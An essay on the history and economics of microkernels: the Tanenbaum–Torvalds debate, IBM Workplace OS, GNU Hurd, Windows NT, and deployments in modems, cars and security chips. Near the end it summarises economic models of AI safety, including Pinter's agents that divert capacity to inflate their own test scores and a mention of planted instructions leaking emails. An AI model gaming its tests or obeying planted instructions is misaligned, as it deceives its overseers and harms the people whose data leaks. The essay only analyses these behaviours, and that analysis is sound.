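Tanenbaum wrote that, among people who design operating systems, "Microkernels have won". He thought performance had been the only real argument for monolithic kernels, and he considered it settled, partly because Rashid had published measurements of Mach. The following year, Chen and Bershad published results showing Mach's processor overhead. Tanenbaum also objected that Linux was tied to Intel's 80x86 processors, which he expected newer designs to replace gradually. He added, perhaps not quite seriously, that in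 five years everyone would be running the free GNU system on a Sun workstation.

These predictions failed for desktops and servers. Intel-compatible processors dominated both for decades, and programmers adapted Linux to many other processors. Tanenbaum had better evidence for his claim that microkernels were already in commercial use. He had heard that QNX, a microkernel system, had about 200,000 installations.

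Torvalds largely accepted the theory. He agreed that microkernels were "nicer" and wrote that he would not have started Linux if the GNU kernel had been ready the previous spring. His case for Linux was that it was available. His one complaint about performance was that MINIX's file system handled only one request at a time. While one program read a slow floppy disk, every other program that needed a file had to wait. In a monolithic kernel, Torvalds argued, each program runs the file-system code on its own behalf, so several requests can proceed together without extra work. A file server on a microkernel can also handle several requests at once, but it needs additional code to do so, which is a small example of a c above 1.

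Users who had left MINIX gave other reasons. Peter MacDonald listed two in order of importance: Linux was free, and Torvalds accepted new features. MINIX did not support the 386 processor's more advanced functions, and it had no virtual memory, internet networking or graphical windows. Tanenbaum had declined many such additions because he wanted students to be able to understand the whole system.

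MINIX cost $169. Tanenbaum pointed out that the licence allowed two backup copies, so the effective price was below $60 a copy, and he doubted that money was the real issue. But the licence let users publish improvements only as lists of changes, which each new user had to apply to a purchased copy. Charles Hedrick of Rutgers University, who wrote that "availability wins out over technical quality every time," said he had left MINIX partly because this restriction made a 386 version impractical for newcomers.

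The people who wrote in were a small group of enthusiasts. Tanenbaum counted 10 unhappy messages from a readership of 43,000. But these people's unpaid work built Linux, so their reasons matter more than their number suggests. Some, including Ts'o, raised the overhead of copying data and switching between programs, but the reasons people gave for leaving MINIX were mostly its licence and missing features. The debate therefore offers little evidence that speed was the main cause.

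### IBM's Workplace OS

IBM made the most expensive attempt to win these markets with a microkernel. Fleisch and Co, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, put the cost at nearly $2 billion, about 0.6% of IBM's revenue over five years. They based their account on the source code, IBM's documents, press reports and questions to the company.

The project began in January 1991. IBM planned to improve Mach 3.0 and use it in everything from handheld devices to supercomputers. Several "personalities" would run on top of it at once, each making the machine behave like a different operating system, such as OS/2, DOS or Unix. Shared servers would provide the services that the personalities had in common, such as file systems and networking. At a trade show in late 1992, IBM demonstrated OS/2, DOS and Unix on Mach.

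The plan then shrank in stages. In 1993 Gerstner announced that the microkernel would not replace AIX. According to Fleisch and Co, IBM realised that many AIX customers would not accept a slower system, and it feared losing sales to Hewlett-Packard and Sun. A later attempt at an AIX personality ran into trouble because AIX stored the bytes of a number in the opposite order from OS/2 and the microkernel. IBM stopped that work in January 1995. Apple declined an invitation to use the microkernel for its own system, saying that the microkernel needed too many resources.

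IBM released the microkernel in October 1995 and cancelled the project soon afterwards. The delivered system supported only one personality. OS/2 Museum's *OS/2 Warp, PowerPC Edition* says that the resulting version of OS/2 largely lacked networking and that one of its documents was mostly a list of missing or incomplete features. In June 1995, IBM had already shipped computers with the same family of processors running the ordinary AIX and Windows NT.

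IBM had sped up message passing, which people usually blame for microkernels' poor performance. Fleisch and Co measured an empty request and reply at 14 µs on a 100 MHz PowerPC, against a published 230 µs for Mach on a 50 MHz Intel 486. After adjusting for the PowerPC's much greater speed, they found that IBM's messages took a little over a third as much processor work as Mach's, but about eight times as much as Liedtke's.

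They concluded that IBM's worst mistake was underestimating the personalities, not the microkernel. The designers of each system had to agree on how to divide it into shared services, and five divisions of the company were involved. The case also exposes a weakness in the simple arithmetic above. Press reports put about 400 programmers on the microkernel and 1,500 on OS/2, so the project did not fail for lack of staff. Because the programmers had to coordinate with one another, output did not rise in proportion to their number.

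Freeman Rawson, an IBM engineer, put more of the blame on performance. In *Experience with the development of a microkernel-based, multiserver operating system* (1997), he wrote that passing messages suited modern processors poorly and slowed the system down. He also found no good way to divide several existing systems into shared servers without making the servers too large and complex. In the trade press, Hesh Wiener cited reports that supporting such different systems made the machines very slow, or expensive when fast. That slowness came from trying to support several operating systems at once, which a microkernel doesn't need to do to isolate a disk driver.

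Poor performance therefore lost IBM its AIX customers, or at least gave the company a reason not to risk losing them. It explains less about OS/2, because IBM never finished the microkernel version.

### GNU Hurd

The GNU Project, which Richard Stallman founded to produce a free Unix-like system, had almost everything except a kernel by 1990. For the kernel, it developed the Hurd, a set of servers running on Mach. In the GNU Project's *hurd and linux*, Stallman explains that no free Unix-like kernel existed when the work began, and he knew of no other plan to write one.

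The project could not start properly until Mach was available, and in its January 1991 newsletter the GNU Project was still hoping that Carnegie Mellon would release it on suitable terms. Torvalds began Linux that spring. By his own account, he wrote a working kernel in less than a year with no previous knowledge. Its complete source code was about 200 kilobytes compressed, while the part of Mach specific to the 386 processor took up more than 800.

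When Linux appeared, the GNU developers considered dropping the Hurd. They continued because they had heard that Linux would be hard to port to other processors, thought its design was no better than that of ordinary Unix, and had already put in years of work. About two decades after work on the Hurd began, *Many many many years*, an article in the online magazine *The H*, quoted Stallman admitting that the Hurd "still doesn't run well". He suspected that the design had fundamental problems that nobody knew about in 1990.

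Speed was rarely the stated reason for the Hurd's delays. In 2002 Stallman postponed a production release because the Hurd could not handle large disk partitions or fast serial connections, according to Slashdot's *GNU/Hurd Delayed To Fix Disk Size, Serial I/O Limitations*. Linux already had both of these standard functions.

The Hurd also shows how long the compatibility trap can last. After 35 years, about a quarter of the free software packages that Debian distributes still did not build for it, even though the source code of every package was available. Debian (2025) reported that about 72% of its packages were available for the Hurd. The figure had reached about 75% by early 2026, according to Phoronix's *GNU Hurd Is "Almost There"* (2026), but hardware drivers still lagged well behind those for Linux. The Hurd's developers were catching up by using a layer that runs drivers from NetBSD,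 a monolithic system.

The Hurd fits the catch-up argument better than any other case. It began before Linux but fell behind, as expected from the arithmetic when c is above 1 and the Hurd's team is no larger than Linux's. It is poor evidence about speed, because few people ever had a Hurd system complete enough to compare. Its developers also changed course several times, including moves to different microkernels, so some of the delay came from their decisions rather than the design.

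### Windows NT 4.0

Windows NT provides the clearest evidence that performance mattered. Its kernel was a hybrid from the first version, with the file systems, networking and memory management in privileged mode. Byte (1994) reported that IBM and others therefore disputed Microsoft's claim to have a microkernel system. In versions up to 3.51, however, one large component, which managed the windows and most of the drawing on the screen, ran as a separate, unprivileged server. Microsoft moved this code into the kernel in version 4.0, released in 1996.

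Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* explains why the company moved NT's graphics server into the kernel. On a 100 MHz Pentium, switching between a program and the graphics server took 60 to 70 µs, while switching into the kernel took 4 to 5 µs. Microsoft had already tried the usual remedies: a fast message path, shared memory for large items such as images, and sending drawing commands in batches. After the move, programs such as PowerPoint displayed information 15 to 20% faster. Because NT looked the same as Windows 95, Microsoft also expected customers to compare the two and easily notice a difference in speed.

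The paper rejects pure microkernels in general as "too slow" and says that no commercial system used one, although QNX, a microkernel system, had been on sale for years. Its evidence is narrower than this claim. Microsoft expected NT 4.0 as a whole to run at about the same speed as the previous version, because a more elaborate desktop would use up much of the gain. Some drawing became slower. Microsoft's support note *2D Vector Performance on WinNT 4.0 Slower Than on 3.51* attributes the slowdown to extra memory allocations in the new kernel code and offers a fix.

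Microsoft's switches also took longer than isolation itself requires. On L4Linux, a complete request and reply took about 4 µs on a 133 MHz Pentium, close to the time NT needed just to enter its own kernel on a slightly slower chip. The two measurements are not exactly alike, and L4Linux was a research system that appeared a year after NT 4.0, but they suggest a better message path could have recovered most of the lost performance. Microsoft had a product to ship, and moving the code was quicker.

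Microsoft argued that customers lost no reliability, because NT already shut down if the graphics server failed, even when the server ran outside the kernel. This is a reasonable argument for a system that could not restart the server, but it does not cover attacks. Before the change, an attacker who exploited a bug in the server's drawing code still had to get past the boundary around the kernel. Afterwards, the same bug could give the attacker control of the whole machine. Microsoft said the move would not affect security, except by making the design easier to document.

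Performance was the stated reason here, and the measurements support it for graphics, but they do not show that a fast microkernel would have been too slow for the rest of Windows.

### Apple's kernel

Apple's computers and phones run a kernel called XNU, which contains a large part of Mach. XNU keeps Mach's threads, memory management and messages, but its file systems and networking come from BSD, a free version of Unix. Programs reach them through ordinary system calls. Because the BSD code runs in the same privileged address space as the Mach code, XNU lacks the isolation that made Mach 3.0 a microkernel.

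Apple inherited much of this when it bought NeXT in the 1990s and built its modern system on NeXT's work. NeXT had started from Mach 2.5, a version from before researchers at Carnegie Mellon moved the Unix code out of the kernel. Running that code in the kernel therefore continued an existing design rather than abandoning a working set of isolated servers.

liam-on-linux (2010), in *Whatever happened to the GNU HURD?*, contrasts the two products of the same research. Apple bolted a "great monolithic lump" of Unix code onto Mach and ended up with the best-selling Unix in history. The GNU developers tried to do it properly, and found it extremely hard. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Apple also had money, its own hardware and loyal customers. It does show that a kernel descended from Mach could succeed commercially once somebody avoided the work of separating its services.

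Speed may also have influenced Apple, which helped develop MkLinux. MkLinux's heavy performance losses on the AIM benchmark would discourage anyone who had only Mach to work with. But those results don't establish why Apple made its choice, and the existing code is enough to explain it.

### Price, licence and timing

Linux's main rivals on servers were commercial versions of Unix, most of them monolithic, rather than microkernels. Ts'o recalls that Linux's early strength was in clusters of hundreds or thousands of cheap PCs, which gave more computing for the money than one large machine. Google's early machines, bare circuit boards resting on cardboard, were far cheaper than Sun's big E10K servers. Free versions of BSD were also monolithic, yet they ended up far behind Linux. These results are explained by price, licence and timing, not by the structure of the kernel.

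The same causes could have favoured a microkernel if one had been ready. In 1991 and 1992, a student might have wanted a free Unix for a 386 PC, but MINIX was neither free nor complete, and the GNU kernel did not exist yet. A usable microkernel system with an open licence might well have attracted the volunteers who went to Linux. Torvalds said he would not have begun Linux if the GNU kernel had been ready, which supports this, though people's accounts of what they would have done are never strong evidence.

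Microkernels' early slowness hurt them mainly because of its timing. Between 1990 and 1996, companies and volunteers were choosing the systems that would dominate desktops and servers, and the microkernel most of them knew was Mach. Mach was slow enough to put off AIX customers, and it gave microkernels in general a bad reputation. By the time L4Linux showed in 1997 that the performance loss could be small, Windows and Linux already had the programs, drivers and developers, so their users had no reason to switch to a microkernel that was nearly as fast.

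By 2000, researchers knew that speed was only part of the problem. Gefflaut, Tidswell and colleagues (2000), at IBM's research centre, wrote that both "poor performance and software engineering complexity" had held back the first systems made of many servers. Yet much of the later work went into speed, which L4 had already solved. In x86.lol's *FOSDEM Edition* (January 2025), an engineer who spent much of a career on microkernels complains that developers get excited about making a message five processor cycles faster, which rarely helps users. Each company builds its own system instead of contributing to a common one, and none has found an application in which a microkernel is obviously better than Linux.

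Fragmentation makes the catch-up problem worse. If the 50 engineers in the first row of the table are split across five separate kernels, each kernel gains fewer than 7 units a year, while the monolithic one gains 100. The engineer suggests that the people who start such projects may be badly suited to uniting them, because starting a new operating system takes a refusal to compromise, which makes it harder to attract other developers.

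## Who bears the cost of failure, and what buyers can see

Better safety evidently didn't persuade desktop users to switch to a microkernel. A safer product can lose even when its benefits to society exceed its price, because buyers may be unable to tell that it is safer, or because other people suffer the losses when the unsafe product fails. An established product also has advantages unrelated to its quality.

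### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Sellers know whether their car is good or a "lemon" (a bad one), but buyers don't. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, applied the idea to computer security. It explained the idea with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain on sale and the price falls to $1,000.

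Akerlof's own model has a more extreme result. The quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, and the average quality of those is p/2. Such a car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer on average, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys a car.

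Buyers can measure an operating system's speed in an afternoon but can't measure its resistance to attack. A vendor that spends a year isolating its drivers can't charge extra for the work if a rival that did nothing makes the same claims. In Akerlof's terms, good quality raises buyers' average expectation, so the reward goes mainly to sellers as a group and very little goes to the seller who paid for the improvement.

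Akerlof's model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but software vendors often don't know how many security holes their product has. Akerlof notes that trade continues normally when both sides have the same estimate of quality. The market for insecure software therefore doesn't collapse, but vendors still earn nothing from improvements that buyers can't see. Publishing the source code, as Linux developers do, helps only buyers who have the resources to examine millions of lines.

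Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences to practise a trade. Official certification of products works similarly and matters a good deal for aircraft and cars. Software companies usually disclaim liability in their licences, which rules out most guarantees. Brand names can make matters worse. Anderson observes that managers often choose well-known suppliers whose products they know to be inferior, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

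### Harm that falls on other people

Even a buyer who knows which product is safer may not pay for it if someone else bears the loss. Anderson's main example comes from his earlier survey of cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. The countries no doubt differed in other ways, but the lower spending is hard to explain unless American banks were more careful about what they bought.

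Computer owners are in a similar position to those careless banks when attackers use their machines against others. In early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that people might willingly spend $100 on software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. He proposed charging the operators of the networks that carried the traffic from its source, since they could put pressure on their users. A safer kernel has the same problem, because some of its benefit goes to strangers whom the buyer's machine would otherwise have attacked.

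Anderson's 2001 paper helped start the field of security economics. The field's first workshop took place in June 2002, and Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* that the field later began to influence government policy.

### Network effects and lock-in

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, put the compatibility trap into a mathematical model. Each customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product. Here r is what the product is worth to that customer by itself, and v(y) is the extra value of expecting y people to use it or something compatible with it. For a computer, the extra value comes mostly from the programs that other companies will write. Two incompatible products can both sell only if price minus network value is the same for each:

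**p₁ − v(y₁) = p₂ − v(y₂)**

The products in the model are otherwise identical and cost the same to make, yet one firm may end up with all the customers just because everyone expected it to. With different expectations, the same market could have several sellers or a different winner.

The model leaves out differences in safety, but one is easy to add. Suppose each buyer values the safer system's extra safety at $50 a year, but the established system has programs worth $300 a year more. The safer system then sells only if it is at least $250 a year cheaper. At equal prices, a buyer who moves alone loses $250 a year, even though each buyer would gain $50 a year, less the cost of moving, if all buyers and software companies moved together.

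Compatibility would solve this problem, but Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose it, even when it would benefit society. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. Linux is an exception, because anyone may copy its interfaces, as the L4Linux team did.

Switching costs have a similar effect. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, explain that locked-in customers can't easily respond when a more efficient supplier appears. They add that firms compete for customers before lock-in begins, for example with low introductory prices, sometimes more fiercely than in ordinary competition. But customers who choose a product for its introductory price may keep an unsafe one for years.

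The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think this literature exaggerates the problem, because ownership and contracts can deal with many network effects. The owner of a new operating system could, for instance, pay software companies to write programs for it and recover the money once customers arrive. But this can be expensive, and OS/2 still lacked programs even though its owner, IBM, was one of the richest companies in the industry.

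### Shipping first

In markets like these, one firm often takes most of the customers, so being early is extremely valuable. Anderson cites a theoretical result that a vendor's customer base is worth what it would cost those customers in total to switch to a competitor. By that rule, a million customers who would each have to spend $200 to leave are worth $200 million. Anderson therefore considers it rational in many such markets to follow what he calls the Microsoft philosophy of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

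A vendor in a hurry also needs other companies to write programs for its system, and compulsory security makes those programs harder to write. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications either ran with an administrator's rights or needed equally dangerous services. In Anderson's view, NT's customers had bought a protection that application developers bypassed for their own convenience. He gives examples but doesn't test this explanation against others. Microsoft also had to keep older programs running, many of which were written to run with full control of the machine.

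Anderson's argument applies to microkernels because he considered a small trusted computing base one of the few ways to give defenders a chance. He imagined a large system with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds many more, but probably not that one. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs a year and has a 10% chance of finding the attacker's bug. His assumptions give 10,000 bugs and a chance of about 1%, which makes his point stronger.

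Defenders could escape this arithmetic by making the security-critical part small enough that they could find all its bugs. Anderson thought vendors were unlikely to do so soon, because doing so would make applications harder to write and the platform less attractive to developers. Engineers later built such kernels, including seL4, but the major desktop vendors didn't adopt them.

### An adoption inequality

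A rough inequality can combine these arguments. None of the economists above proposed it, and it leaves out a great deal. A buyer chooses the safer design when

**chance of failure per year × loss × share of the loss the buyer bears × share of the risk the buyer believes the design removes**

is greater than

**lost performance + missing software + switching cost**

with all the costs expressed per year. The loss includes harm to everyone. Harm to others enters the formula through the third term and hidden quality through the fourth. Network effects determine how much software is missing, and lock-in raises the switching cost.

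The figures in this table are invented. The first column is for one office PC. The second is for a car maker choosing brake controller software for one model, with annual sales of 500,000 cars.

| | Office PC | Brake controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious failure per year | 5% | 1% |
| Total loss | $20,000 | $500 million |
| Share the buyer bears | 30% | 80% |
| Share of risk the buyer believes is removed | 20% | 50% |
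| **Benefit to the buyer per year** | **$60** | **$2 million** |
| Lost performance | $30 | $250,000 |
| Missing software | $250 | $100,000 |
| Switching cost, spread over several years | $120 | $600,000 |
| **Cost to the buyer per year** | **$400** | **$950,000** |

The car maker, unlike the office, chooses the safer design. Its controller runs one fixed program, so the availability of other software hardly matters. The car maker also pays for most of the damage from a failure itself, through recalls and lawsuits, and has engineers who can judge the design.

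Suppose the safer design would actually halve the office PC's risk. Society would then gain 5% × $20,000 × 50% = $500 a year, more than the $400 cost, but the office would still reject the design. Eliminating the performance loss would only reduce the cost to $370. The office's benefit would rise to $200 if it had to bear the whole loss from a failure, or to $150 if it only learned the true reduction in risk. It would switch if both happened. These figures probably understate the benefit to society, because much of the missing software would appear if everyone switched.

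The result for the brake controller isn't guaranteed either. If the car maker bore only 30% of the loss, its benefit would fall to $750,000 and it would keep the older design.

The inequality works badly for very large losses. A company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage bears at most 1% of the loss, regardless of its legal liability. It will then give almost no weight to the worst outcomes in its own calculation.

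### An AI provider and its customers

AI adds a further complication, because one company often trains the model and others deploy it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to several competing firms. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation. The provider bears none of this loss directly. The model has four steps:

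1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety investment by the number of training examples. If the provider collects n examples and a firm collects k, the firm's cost per unit of output is

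**cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β**

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the size of the safety penalty, and β is how quickly the penalty shrinks with more examples. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit a firm's task less well than the firm's own examples do. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the firm's.

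Each firm's target for the total number of examples depends on how much accidents reduce its profit and how much examples cost. The firm collects whatever the provider's contribution doesn't cover. If the target is 500 and the provider's contribution is worth 100, the firm collects 400.

The provider may invest too little because its work benefits every firm, but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Suppose ρ is again 0.5, and the provider charges a fixed subscription and can bargain for half the gain. While the firms are still doing their own safety work, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would pay for more as a group, but each bargains separately.

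In this situation each firm makes up the shortfall to reach its own safety target, so the chatbots are just as safe. But safety becomes more expensive, because every firm repeats work that the provider could have done once. The shortfall reduces safety only where the provider does so much that the firms have stopped investing in safety themselves.

Competition pushes the firms the other way. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Because some of its gain comes at their expense, each firm invests more than would be best for the industry as a whole. With five firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β equal to 1, each firm's target is about 1.9 times the level that would maximise joint profit. But adding more firms lowers each one's profit, and so each invests less.

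An industry can invest more than is best for its profit and still not invest enough for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts what consumers gain from the products but not the harm they suffer from accidents. When he adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of investment may go up or down. Safer models cause less harm per use, but they also make the product cheaper, so people use it more.

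Tsoy also considers minimum safety standards, assuming perfect enforcement. A minimum for the finished chatbots has no effect if it is below the firms' target. If it is above the target, the firms do more safety work and the provider does no less. A minimum for the provider's model never reduces total safety, although the firms may cut back their own safety work. If the provider was investing too little, a moderate minimum can raise the industry's profit. Standards that are too strict can make firms stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect once he includes bargaining and competition.

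In Tsoy's model, splitting the existing liability between provider and firms changes only the fee, because the provider passes its share on to the firms. Both sides negotiate with each other and know what accidents cost. The rule about who paid made a large difference with cash machines because the banks' customers had no comparable way to bargain. Liability rules therefore matter most when the victims have no part in the contract.

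Two assumptions limit what Tsoy's model can explain about agents. It covers frequent, smaller errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety investment never makes an AI system less useful, because developers can preserve its abilities by mixing in other training data. That may be reasonable for teaching a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it doesn't cover a platform that makes an agent safer by withholding its access to email, where the main drawback is the lost function.

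### Misaligned agents and shared losses

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) studies losses that spread beyond the firm using the AI. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent values both its firm's profit and a score of its own, such as a test result it can improve without doing the work the test was meant to measure. An agent can divert some capacity from useful work to improving this score.

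Market prices discourage diversion to some extent. When agents divert more, they do less useful work, and firms want fewer employees to work alongside them. Wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Since the agents care partly about profit, this gives them a reason to divert less.

Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a shared loss that destroys part of everyone's output. This risk lowers the profit an agent can expect from useful work but doesn't affect its test score, so when some agents divert more, the others have more reason to do the same. For one set of invented values, the market can settle with agents diverting either 3% or 87% of their capacity.

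Each firm in the model treats the shared risk as fixed, because its own effect on that risk is tiny. With a single industry, firms therefore tend to buy too much AI capacity. In one of Pinter's illustrations, the best amount for society is about 14% below the market outcome. With two industries, one of them can instead buy too little. Firms can also pay to check their agents' work, for instance with hidden tests, and people are better off if firms together move a little spending from capacity to checking.

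To gauge realistic values, Pinter asked four language models for three sets of estimates each. Their central estimates all led to a single outcome, in which agents divert 1 to 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a shared loss is 0.1 to 1.3%. These results rest on the models' guesses, and Pinter notes that the low diversion was largely an input to the calculation.

Tsoy and Pinter reach different conclusions about firms mainly because they assign losses differently. Tsoy's firms bear the losses from their own accidents, so they have good reason to prevent them. Pinter's firms, like Varian's computer owners, share a loss that none of them can noticeably reduce alone. Price discipline also depends on agents pursuing their firm's profit, so prices would do little to restrain an agent following instructions that an attacker has planted.

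### Performance taxes and alignment windfalls

Leike warns in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. That tax is the cost side of the inequality, and for a customer who spends $1 million a year on a model, it comes to $100,000. If customers can't see the added safety, or other people get the benefit, nothing offsets the cost for those customers. When customers can switch easily, a tax is more dangerous for the company that charges it, but they would also move quickly to a safer model if they could recognise it.

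Leike's example of DALL·E 2 is weak evidence for his warning. Stable Diffusion, one of the less restricted rivals that won more users, was also free to download, which could explain much of its popularity. The example doesn't show how much usefulness the restrictions removed, so it can't support a figure such as 10%.

Leike notes that even a company with no rivals would have reasons to avoid the tax, because a less capable model is worth less to customers and every day of delay loses sales.

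Some safety work makes money, however. People in the field use "alignment windfall" for an investment that should help keep much more powerful future AI aligned and also raises the company's profit within about a year. The clearest example is the training that led people to prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3, although Leike cautions that OpenAI's tests didn't count the effect of content restrictions, which may make a model less useful. The research assistant Elicit, which splits a question into small steps that people can check, may be another. Its customers are researchers who need accurate answers, so the checkable steps are part of what they pay for.

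With a windfall, the cost side of the inequality is negative, and buyers will choose the safer product even if they know nothing about its safety. But windfalls mostly come from preventing failures that customers notice. A model that follows its user's instructions is a better product from the first day, but protection against a hidden instruction to leak a colleague's emails makes no visible difference on most days. When that protection fails, much of the harm falls on the colleague.

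Companies also can't pursue windfalls they don't know about, and a company that finds one may keep it secret. Public attention can create new windfalls by giving customers a reason to pay for safety. Volvo, for example, spent decades advertising its crumple zones and airbags to people who already knew that they and their families would be the ones hurt in a crash.

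## Where microkernels did win: modems, cars, aircraft and security chips

Companies that build phones and aircraft, like the car maker choosing a brake controller, can usually judge an operating system and often bear the cost when it fails. Microkernels have done well with these customers, though not always because of their safety.

### Modems

A phone's modem processor handles its connection to the mobile network. Qualcomm, a leading maker of these chips, began running its modem software on L4 in phones sold from 2006. Open Kernel Labs (2009), the company that supported this version of L4, reported that at least 100 million handsets contained it by June 2008. Heiser and Elphinstone cite a company announcement of 1.5 billion devices by January 2012.

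Heiser, who co-founded Open Kernel Labs, describes Qualcomm's reasons in *OK Labs Story (1)* (2014), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. Qualcomm's modem software and its phone system, BREW, had grown to millions of lines of code, all in one address space, which made faults very hard to trace. Qualcomm tried to add memory protection to its own kernel, REX, but failed.

Qualcomm's other reason for using L4 was legal. Motorola wanted to use Qualcomm chips in phones that ran Linux. Linux's licence requires anyone who distributes software derived from it to publish the source code, so Qualcomm wanted to keep its own code separate from Linux. L4 could run Linux as an isolated program, and L4's licence did not require Qualcomm to publish its source code. The trade-press report *Open source virtualization technology sees commercial use* (LinuxDevices, 2005) presented the kernel mainly as a way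 to run Linux in a virtual machine.

Qualcomm decided to put L4 into production about half a year after signing its first consulting contract. Phones that ran Linux on L4 mattered little in the end. Motorola's project was long delayed, partly because people there doubted that Linux would run fast enough on L4. On the ARM9 processors of the time, it ran faster than Linux alone, because ordinary Linux emptied the cache whenever it switched programs and L4 did not. But smartphones soon gained a second, more powerful processor for applications. Welte (2010) explained in a mailing-list post, *Qualcomm documentation*, that in Qualcomm-based Android phones, L4 ran on the modem processor while Linux ran directly on the application processor.

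Qualcomm later gave up the protection when it replaced ARM with its Hexagon processor in its modems and chose its own kernel, in which all code again shared one address space. microkerneldude's *OK Labs Story (5)* (2014) blames rivalry inside Qualcomm and aggressive negotiating by Open Kernel Labs' chief executive. This is one side's account, but it suggests that even an expert buyer may drop isolation for reasons unrelated to its merits. Heiser believed that L4 still shipped on Qualcomm's auxiliary processors, and estimated total deployment at well over 3 billion.

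Open Kernel Labs earned less from that scale than one might expect, because Qualcomm used the open-source code and paid for consulting rather than a royalty on each chip. The defence company General Dynamics bought Open Kernel Labs in 2012 and closed its Sydney engineering office in 2014, according to microkerneldude (2014).

### Security chips

Apple uses L4 in the Secure Enclave, a part of its chips that has its own processor and protects encryption keys, passcodes, and face and fingerprint data. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes the enclave's kernel as a customised L4 and says the enclave should keep sensitive data safe even if an attacker takes over the main kernel. Every iPhone since the 5s has an enclave, as do most of Apple's other current products. Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices. That figure is an upper limit on the number of enclaves in use, because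 some older devices lack one.

The enclave is clearly meant for safety, but it is less clear how much of that safety comes from the microkernel, because Apple also gives the enclave its own encrypted memory and a processor that runs no other software. Apple does not explain why it chose L4. Speed mattered little, and Apple runs the processor at a lower clock rate to help protect it against attacks that manipulate its clock or power supply.

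Intel's management engine is another small computer inside a larger one. It sits in the chipset, can work while the PC appears to be off, and lets companies manage their machines remotely. In 2017 researchers at the security company Positive Technologies showed that the version Intel introduced in 2015 ran a modified MINIX 3, a later release of Tanenbaum's teaching system. Intel had put it into hundreds of millions of PCs without telling Tanenbaum.

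Tanenbaum wrote in an open letter that Intel's engineers had asked him for changes to reduce MINIX's memory use. He guessed that they also liked its licence, which lets a company keep its modifications secret. Intel has not said why it chose MINIX. A restrictive licence was part of the reason MINIX lost volunteers to Linux in 1992, and the later permissive licence may have led to its far larger deployment by Intel. Isolation did not make the engine secure, since the same researchers found a bug in 2017 that let them run their own code on it.

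### Cars

QNX has the longest commercial record of any microkernel in cars. It runs dashboards, entertainment screens and driver-assistance systems.

| Date | Vehicles with QNX software |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | over 50 million |
| 2020 | about 175 million |
| December 2025 | over 275 million |

The 2015 figure comes from QNX (2015). Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported the latest count, by Counterpoint Research, and an increase of 100 million since 2020. In June 2026 QNX still gave the number as more than 275 million. Counterpoint based its count on how many QNX products had shipped and how many cars contained them. The shipments should be fairly easy to count because most carmakers pay a royalty for each unit.

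The table implies that the number of vehicles using QNX has grown by about 20 million a year since 2020, equal to somewhat over a fifth of world production. It does not show how many of these vehicles rely on QNX for safety-critical functions, since a car counts even if QNX runs only its entertainment screen.

QNX originally sold its system on real-time response, which means reacting within a guaranteed time rather than being fast on average. A monolithic kernel can also provide this, but a small kernel makes it easier to work out the longest possible delay. QNX now sells the system largely on its safety certificates, but these cannot explain how it got into cars, because it had been in the car business for more than a decade when the industry's software safety standard, ISO 26262, appeared in 2011.

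seL4 entered mass-produced cars in 2024 with the ONVO L60, an electric car from the Chinese maker NIO. Huawei also uses a microkernel of its own in phones and cars. NIO built a system called SkyOS-M around seL4, with separate servers for processes, files, networking, devices and time, and a separate program for each driver. In Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy (2024), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, three of its engineers reported finding around 3,000 defects during testing. Only two were in the kernel, both in code for running several processor cores, which the proof of seL4 does not cover.

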